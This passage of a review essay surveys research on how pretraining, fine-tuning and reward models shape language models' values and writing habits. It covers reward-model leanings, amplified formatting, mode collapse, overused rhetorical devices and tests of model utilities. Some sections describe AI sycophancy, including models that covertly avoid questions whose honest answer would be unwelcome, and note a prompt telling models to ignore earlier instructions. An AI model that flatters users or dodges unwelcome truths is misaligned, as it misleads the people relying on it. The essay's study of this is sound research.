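Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast between love and freedom more systematically. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement and freedom, with words such as "success" and "capability", and communion covers relationships and care, with words such as "love" and "friends". They also varied the question, combining three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting one word to make 27 questions about the best thing, and they wrote 27 matching questions about the worst.

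The test again used ten reward models from RewardBench. Four were based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, and all started from instruction-tuned versions. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that gave high scores to words like "freedom" in any context would also have ranked them highly as the worst thing.

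The two groups' averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the groups overlap considerably. If the rankings followed a normal distribution, a random one from the higher group would exceed a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models also leaned toward agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words, such as those for love and harmony (3.67), than agency words, such as those for freedom and opportunity (2.33). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

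A second dictionary, based on five moral foundations, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher as both the best and the worst thing, which is hard to interpret as a value. The evidence is therefore clearest for agency and communion, which the researchers chose for the rest of their work after seeing how clear it was.

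The groups also differ in model size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The comparison of published reward models can't by itself show that the base model is responsible.

### The same split in the language models

If reward models inherit the leaning, the language models they start from should have it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned, as an answer, to each of the 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists that were single tokens in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. So did the pretrained versions, which had not been through instruction or preference tuning. This is the most direct evidence that the difference begins in pretraining,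 although it comes from only one small model in each family.

The researchers then looked for the largest differences between the two families without choosing the words in advance. In principle they could rank every token by the implicit reward between the two models, the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In practice the ranking fills with junk. Suppose Gemma gives some stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write the symbol. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

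MWLR = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a token. This mixture-weighted log ratio is about 0.000000003 for the stray symbol. For a word that Gemma writes 10% of the time and Llama 60%, it is 0.63.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared this copy with the original, the measure ranked those ten words above all others.

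In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" came second to last, just above a Markdown marker for bold type. Across all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was always one of the bottom two tokens. The gap generally grew with the size of either model, so the difference is not limited to small models. However, all 21 comparisons used the same question and instruction-tuned models, so the results also reflect whatever Google and Meta did after pretraining.

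### Training different models on the same choices

Christian and colleagues tested whether the difference remains when the raters' choices are identical. They trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and preference pairs for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

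In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start of training. The Gemma-based model gradually ranked agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model ranked "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. The two models moved closer together until about a third of the way through training, when their rankings settled with a gap remaining. Differences between raters can't explain that gap, because both models learned from the same choices.

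The preference data did have an effect, though. Its source made little difference across the runs, but the final gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view, because general-purpose preference data, which nobody had designed to balance freedom against love, largely erased a leaning from pretraining. The largest run used only an eighth of Unified Feedback, so a bigger one might have erased the rest.

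Two further comparisons suggest that more data does not always narrow the gap. A pair of published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a penalty that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues did not run a version without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. They also trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and these leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma ones did. The gap between the Qwen models and the other two groups did not narrow during the Skywork run, and it persisted even with 106,000 pairs.

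All of these training runs used models of 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the researchers tracked them with one-word answers to a single question. In the 2025 study, searches for high-scoring answers several tokens long gave patterns similar to those for single tokens. However, neither study shows how the leaning would affect an ordinary paragraph of advice.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied chatbots instead of reward models, and their questions were closer to everyday conversation. In one, somebody has baked a cake that deserves a single star and asks how it tasted. The language model chooses among eight replies, which consist of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists use for polite speech:

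P(reply | true opinion) ∝ exp(α × [w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression])

Information measures how well the reply conveys the speaker's true opinion, and kindness measures how good the reply is likely to make the listener feel. Impression measures how well the reply shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe the trade-off among these three, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best reply.

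Murthy and colleagues started with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and tuned each on two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO. The weights the models placed on values such as information and kindness shifted most in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, and HH-RLHF generally raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with every dataset and method, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge. They converged in one respect under PPO, where all the models ended with a similar balance of honesty and kindness in the impression they projected, perhaps because the same reward model scored the answers in every PPO run.

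Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every run with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. The finding also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Unlike Christian's and Murthy's experiments, this one began before instruction tuning, so it isolates the pretrained model's effect. But what holds for cognitive biases may not hold for values, and the experiment did not include preference tuning.

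### Which stage of training sets the values

The strongest challenge to this view comes from evidence about supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models from the end of pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

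Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. After the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and most of that rise came in the first tenth of training. The same pretrained model became more supportive by 0.15 when fine-tuned on the synthetic Alpaca dataset. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The choice of dataset should not have mattered so much if pretraining had fixed the model's stance.

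Preference tuning on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is a little strong, since support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO on UltraFeedback. They attribute the stability to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 when the chosen answers supported immigration, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when they opposed it. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either case, probably because of the KL penalty.

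Bhatia and Murthy, with their colleagues, both found that most of the change comes early in a stage of training, and that ordinary preference data leaves much of the starting model's profile in place. Christian's reward models behaved similarly. The studies differ on where that profile comes from because they were designed differently. Murthy and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so what they attribute to the base model may partly come from its developer's fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues could observe the effect of fine-tuning but deliberately did not study pretraining.

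Evidence from much larger models has the same ambiguity. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. On tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, these models behaved much like the finished models, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this, and they do not claim that it holds for other model families. The result limits how much reinforcement learning can have contributed, but it does not show how much of the behavior came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

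Even if fine-tuning plays a large role, a model's values may still come from human raters. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences, so a model that imitates them may acquire the tastes of those earlier raters. Answers can pass on a leaning even when they contain no opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained teacher models to side with one social group or another, then fine-tuned smaller models on the teachers' answers to 5,000 school mathematics problems. The smaller models shifted towards their teachers' side on opinion questions.

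In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in their training documents and found an average correlation of 0.88. In OLMo 3, the one model whose data they could examine at several stages, the base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, though its answers were less consistent. This fits the view that pretraining supplies the direction of a model's political opinions. But every dataset they examined, from pretraining to DPO, leaned the same way on these issues, so the correlation can't show which data the model learned from.

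Liu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on different mixtures of two groups' survey answers, such as those of Democrats and Republicans, using questions on which the groups' majority answers differed. They counted only the model answers that matched either party's majority. The share of these answers that sided with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the mixture, on questions covered in training. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far. Training on clear and repeated opinions can therefore move the same pretrained model to either side, which rules out the claim that later training only makes small adjustments.

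Preference tuning was much less effective than further supervised fine-tuning at undoing such a leaning. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture brought every model back to roughly equal agreement with the two parties, whereas DPO on a balanced mixture barely changed their leanings. Neutralising a strong leaning with DPO required a mixture with a clear majority of answers from the other side. Models that acquired a leaning early were also harder to sway with a prompt. When told to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage switched on 14% of the questions where they had sided with Democrats, compared with 39% for models that had started neutral and acquired the leaning in the second stage.

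## The view that the style is a by-product nobody wanted

A tuned model can write in a way that neither its raters nor its base model would choose. Suppose a model answers with a list 30% of the time before preference tuning, and raters who compare a list with a paragraph pick the list 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the list's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The formula for the tuned model then gives these odds of a list:

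(0.3 / 0.7) × exp(ln 1.5 / β)

With β at 1, lists rise to 39% of answers. They rise to 76% with β at 0.2 and to 99.9% with β at 0.05, even though raters preferred the paragraph two times in five.

On the by-product view, much of the familiar AI style arises because the reward for each answer doesn't depend on how often the model uses the same device elsewhere. If lists score even slightly higher than paragraphs, the model gets the highest average reward by writing a list every time, even if no rater wanted that many lists. Only the KL penalty limits this tendency.

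The same arithmetic could explain large changes in vocabulary. If the whole reward gap of about 0.10 in Juzek and Ward's experiment with abstracts were due to a single word, a β of about 0.022 would produce the 85-fold rise in "nuanced".

The list example assumes that the gap is the same for every question. If raters like lists for recipes and paragraphs for condolences, a reward model that takes the question into account can learn the difference, and the tuned model will use lists where people want them. Amplification is harmful when people disagree about the same question, or when the reward model fails to learn which questions a feature suits. Training also usually stops short of the exact solution, so a real model may not reach the 99.9% limit.

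### Where people and reward models disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models favour five stylistic features more than people do: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too much with the user) and vagueness (making many general claims where a few specific ones would be more useful). For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that any traces of machine rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, also scored the pairs.

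On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did worse than guessing on jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model clearly favoured it (+0.36).

The results for jargon suggest how this happens. In a sample of the training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed. The original raters may have been choosing better-informed answers that happened to use technical terms, and the reward models learned to give higher scores to the terms themselves.

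The 39.4% figure may overstate the disagreement. Participants could declare a tie, but the measure counts any pair without a majority for the exaggerated answer as a preference against it. The figure is also quite noisy, because each pair received three judgements.

List structure is an exception, because reward models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of these pairs. The models preferred the list-like version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The 65.5% rate in the training data therefore understated how much people like a list when the content is the same, and the reward models were right to favour lists more strongly than it suggested. This weakens the case that lists are a by-product, although people who like a list in one comparison may not want one in every answer.

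Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on these counterexamples. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

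This pattern is roughly what the by-product view predicts. Counterexamples should help where a reward model has learned an accident of the data and do harm where people really like the feature. But the researchers did not tune a chatbot with the repaired reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's writing is unknown.

### Tidy layout and flattery

Some researchers have deliberately trained models to produce tidy layout. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Aesthetics in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o polish the paragraphs, headings and consistency of about 50,000 answers from UltraFeedback. They then trained Llama 3.1 models to rank the polished answer first, the original chosen answer second and the rejected answer third. GPT-4o also judged the layout from images of the formatted answers, and the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against a fixed GPT-4 baseline rose from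 47.9% to 71.9%. Three human annotators also preferred the larger model's layout to that of the best open model in the comparison. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the smaller model's win rate fell from 37.1% to 33.9%, though its scores on two tests of conversation rose.

Preference tuning evidently does not push every model towards heavier formatting, and the result depends on what the preference pairs contain. In a comparison run, Jiang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback's original pairs, and its layout score barely moved, from 47.9% to 48.6%. The score of a version that had previously been through only instruction tuning went from 8.6% to 8.2%.

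The best-known case from deployment is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not want the result, since it withdrew the update. It is harder to tell whether users wanted it, because a thumbs-up records only that one person liked one reply. Someone can enjoy a compliment without wanting an assistant that praises everything, so training on many such ratings can produce a model that few of those users would have asked for.

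However, flattery may come more from people's momentary choices than from errors in a reward model. Before the repair, Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did. The LLM judges in the same study chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with LLM judges may therefore increase flattery.

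### Familiar answers and lost variety

Amplification can also narrow what a model writes when raters have no favourite among the answers. Researchers call this mode collapse: the model gives a few common answers and neglects other good ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it partly to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like what they have encountered before and judge text truer and better when it is easy to process.

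Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The starting model's log probability stands in for familiarity, because that model has learned which texts are common. (The full version has a noise term that does not affect the result.) Substituting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives

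π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Among answers of equal merit, the last factor is constant, so tuning raises each starting probability to a power greater than one. Suppose a model that has to name a colour says "blue" 50% of the time, "green" 30% and "red" 20%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.2, the power is 3.85, so "blue" rises to 86% and "red" falls below 3%, even though no rater cared about blue. In this account, tuning exaggerates a tendency the base model already had.

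To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B to measure familiarity and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5.

These estimates support the existence of the bias but are weaker evidence of its strength in training. Zhang and colleagues used the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. These are equivalent for a one-word answer such as "blue", but for an answer of several hundred words, the power would be much closer to one than an α of 0.57 suggests. Equally correct answers can also differ in other merits, such as clarity, that may go with familiarity.

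They also measured diversity at successive stages of training the version of Tülu 3 built on Llama 3.1 70B. They asked for poems and scored how different the poems' embeddings were, on a scale where 100% would mean no similarity. The base model scored 45.4%, the instruction-tuned model 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. Instruction tuning involves no comparisons, so raters' typicality bias can explain only the fall from 20.8% to 10.8%, which is less than a third of the total loss.

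Other work disagrees about which training stage is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern in AI stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A model could learn that habit by imitation, without any optimisation of a weak preference. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the role markers and special tokens that structure a chat also make a model's answers more alike, even with settings that increase randomness.

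A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers along with their probabilities. After DPO, Tülu's poems had 66.8% of the base model's diversity with this prompt and 23.8% with an ordinary request. Ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" kept producing stories about a lover disappearing, and all three of the researchers' examples included a woman named Elara. With the new prompt, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia and another was about the last star going out.

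The probabilities may not be why this works. When human judges in Zhang and colleagues' test rated variety from 1 to 4, jokes scored 1.83 with an ordinary request, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found verbalized sampling about as good as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse. Either way, tuning has left much of the model's range intact and mainly changed which answers it gives first.

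### Why different models sound alike

If tuning makes each model favour its most common answers even more, and base models learn from much the same text, models from different developers should end up sounding alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

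These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people, so their study can't show whether 25 models are more alike than 25 writers would be.

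The original study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time, which most models compare to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also showed that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

The convergence fits the by-product view, but it also fits other explanations. The main comparison covered finished models, so it cannot show how much of the similarity existed before tuning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or have trained on text written by other models.

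### The eyeball kick

The writer known as Nostalgebraist has described a similar process in fiction. According to a summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, DeepSeek's R1 fills its stories with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that catch the reader's attention at once. Many pair something abstract with something physical. In one AI-written story, a jar of somebody's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor "like liquid amber". Other critics noticed that the same few images, such as shadows, echoes and heartbeats, recur across models.

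Astral Codex Ten attributes the habit to strong pressure on a model of limited ability. Raters with little training compare passages quickly, so a phrase that sounds literary at a glance can win before they notice that it means very little. Such phrases are also easy to produce from a short list of words and a simple formula. Preference tuning would then amplify the habit, since a trick that wins slightly more often than it loses is worth using in every story.

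The evidence for this explanation is weak. Critics picked the examples, and the claim that raters' choices shaped the two models discussed is only an assumption. A proper test would count these phrases in the output of a base model and of the model after each stage of training, then check whether raters had chosen the passages with more of them.

### "Not X, but Y"

Researchers have come closer to such a test with another habit, denying one thing in order to assert another. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting what one has just said. There is little doubt that models overuse the construction in English. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, a broader group that includes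 "rather than", at roughly 12 times the human rate. In Will Oremus's Atlantic article, *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, an OpenAI product manager acknowledged that ChatGPT uses the construction too often.

Boggia suggests that models learn the figure from promotional writing on the web, and that preference tuning then makes it more common because raters like confident phrasing. The measurements can't test this, because they compare three sizes of Claude with human texts and include no base model. In speeches, the models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal questions and answers, they used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested, and the human speeches were at least a century old. If the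 pattern is real, it is evidence against simple amplification, because rewarding the figure itself should make it more frequent in every genre.

One of Boggia's side experiments suggests that preference tuning can have unintended results. A small DPO run on 570 pairs, each with the plainer version as the chosen answer, taught a model to rank the pairs correctly, but the model's use of the figure in Italian rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. In a second trial, supervised fine-tuning on plain answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. A one-line instruction to avoid the figure reduced it by 48–72%, depending on the genre.

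The most detailed evidence concerns Mandarin. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial models used the equivalent construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. It also classified 307 of the models' uses by whether the context gave a reason to reject X and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. Only 1.3% of the uses were defective, but 52.8% were correct and unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of 33 human uses. In one example, a commentary says that Lionel Messi's World Cup title is not merely about having won, though nobody had suggested it was.

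To find the source of the habit, Peng and colleagues then reworded each sentence as "Y, not X" and had five reward models score both versions. For unnecessary uses, three models scored the original higher in 68–77% of the comparisons that were not ties, a fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reworded version. Two LLM judges also favoured the figure, and their preference was no stronger where the context called for it. One judge described the Messi sentence as "slightly odd logically" but chose it for its passion. A reward model or judge that favours a device equally in every context will promote it where it doesn't belong, as the by-product view requires.

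The training records partly support the same conclusion. In all five families of open models, the construction became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning, and in the two families with DPO versions its frequency rose again after DPO. The preference data for those two families also contained it more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2. But ten of the twelve open models used it only about half as often as people do, or less. The overuse appears in commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. To test whether preference pairs that contain the construction cause the increase, Peng and colleagues propose a controlled experiment that would start from one fine-tuned model, edit only those pairs and repeat the training several times.

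### Tired readers

Another explanation is that the prose is fine but readers are tired of seeing it so often. Astral Codex Ten comes close to this position, arguing that little is wrong with R1's better images except that they grate when one appears every three sentences. It extends the argument to taste in general, describing bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks that most people naturally like but experienced audiences can no longer stand.

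This explanation is compatible with half of the by-product view, because amplification would produce that kind of repetition. Raters see one pair of responses at a time, so they can't object to how often a device appears across many responses. The two accounts differ on whether a reader who had never seen AI prose would find anything wrong with an individual sentence.

Peng and colleagues classified uses of the construction by criteria that do not depend on how often a reader has seen it, and their results suggest that some of the sentences are themselves at fault. In 24.1% of models' uses, nothing in the context had raised the X being rejected, compared with 12.1% of people's uses. But the researchers did not ask readers whether the unnecessary uses bothered them. Fatigue from repetition could explain why Juzek and Ward's participants in India disliked abstracts that opened with "delve".

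An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing people who use chatbots heavily with people who rarely see AI prose. Both groups would read matched passages with and without a rhetorical device, in contexts that call for it and contexts that don't, without being told the source of any passage. If the writing itself is the problem, newcomers should mark down the unnecessary uses the first time they see them and accept the necessary ones. If fatigue is the cause, newcomers should have no complaint at first but like the device less with each passage they read, while heavy users should dislike it even where it is needed, including in a nineteenth-century speech.

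What developers should do depends on the answer. If the sentences are at fault, better reward models could teach a model when a device belongs. If readers are tired of seeing the same devices, removing one will only lead to another taking its place, and models need more variety. Boggia proposes matching the human rate for each genre, but that rate may change. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) investigates how language might change if writers avoid words that now look like signs of AI, as some reportedly do. If many writers do this, a model tuned to match today's human rate will stand out again.

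## The view that measured values depend on how the model is asked

In one test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries far above lives in others. In another, it gave lives in every country the same value. Researchers can directly observe a taste, such as overusing lists, but they have to infer a model's values from its answers to questions, and the form of a question can affect the answer. If the tests themselves produce many of these values, as sceptics argue, it makes little sense to ask whether raters, pretraining or optimisation put them into the model. Others hold that models have settled values and that some tests measure them better than others.

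### Fitting a utility to many choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that chatbots have settled values. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 chatbots which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and took the share of replies that favoured an outcome as the probability that the chatbot prefers it. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

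They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would account for all of a model's choices. In their formula, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model but lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others.

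Coherence here means that a single set of utilities predicts the model's choices, including choices the researchers did not use to estimate it. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Coherence alone is weak evidence that the choices express values, though, because a model that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would also be almost perfectly coherent.

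Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether changing the question's wording or presentation changed the utilities. They asked it in seven languages, introduced typing errors, reworded it, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed it after long passages of software code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. They ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and every version made the model choose between two outcomes. The checks are good evidence that the ranking is stable within that format, but they don't test whether it would hold in a different format.

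### Indifference and refusal

A forced choice produces an answer even when a model has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that in such cases models often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit the choices better. The researchers conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. But averaging would improve the fit just as much if the models had a bias towards one position. Under either explanation, a test that uses only one order will show preferences that do not exist.

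The finding about human lives came from the same method. For each country, the researchers estimated how the utility of saving N lives grows with N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's utilities appeared to equate about ten American lives with one Japanese life. Because the utility of N lives is modeled as a ln N + b, modest differences in utility become large ratios. If two countries have the same a, a difference in b of 2.3 times a produces a ten-to-one rate.

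In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. They conclude that the ranking was largely an effect of the format.

Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked outright, so the neutral answers are consistent with their account. "No preference" could be a polite answer that the model learned in training. But a forced choice could equally magnify a leaning too slight to affect any decision in which something else mattered. Neither test can settle this, because both vary only nationality. A better test would give the model a practical task, such as dividing medicine among clinics, and check whether the ranking reappears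 when need and cost also vary.

Refusals can distort results in a similar way. Suppose a model declines to answer a question 90 times in 100, picks one option eight times and picks the other twice. A researcher who discards the refusals will report an 80% preference for the first option, although the model usually declined to choose. Telling the model to reply with a single letter may reduce refusals, but it hides what the model would do if it could decline.

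### Choices that models have to carry out

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that most research on language models has measured only stated preferences. They gave 20 models from ten developers a choice between two tasks, and each model then had to start on the task it chose.

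In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one always twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. At the same lengths, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. A general preference for short answers would not explain this difference.

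In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from Quora, a public question-and-answer site, but the researchers added 20 "leisure" questions. They let models write whatever they liked, then worked out questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of real question. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. A model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time, a difference of 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players.

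The third experiment used professional tasks. Models tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate, but their preferences differed more from model to model than they had for the Quora questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not explain many of these preferences, since developers want models that will do tedious work. If they are right, the preferences probably did not come from the raters either. But the researchers had no base models to compare, so they can't say whether the preferences began in pretraining. They also relied on language models to label the features of the questions, and a model that seems to avoid unwelcome truths may be avoiding something that often accompanies them.

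It is also unclear how much requiring the model to do the task adds. People reveal their preferences when they give up money or time, but a model may give up nothing by doing a tedious task. And users normally ask a chatbot one question at a time, so a tendency to avoid unwelcome questions when offered an alternative may have little effect on ordinary conversations.

The experiments support the claim that more capable models have more coherent preferences, but less strongly than the headline result suggests. Some weaker models had a strong bias towards one position, which creates cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with this bias, the correlation between capability and cycles in the Quora experiment weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. In the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

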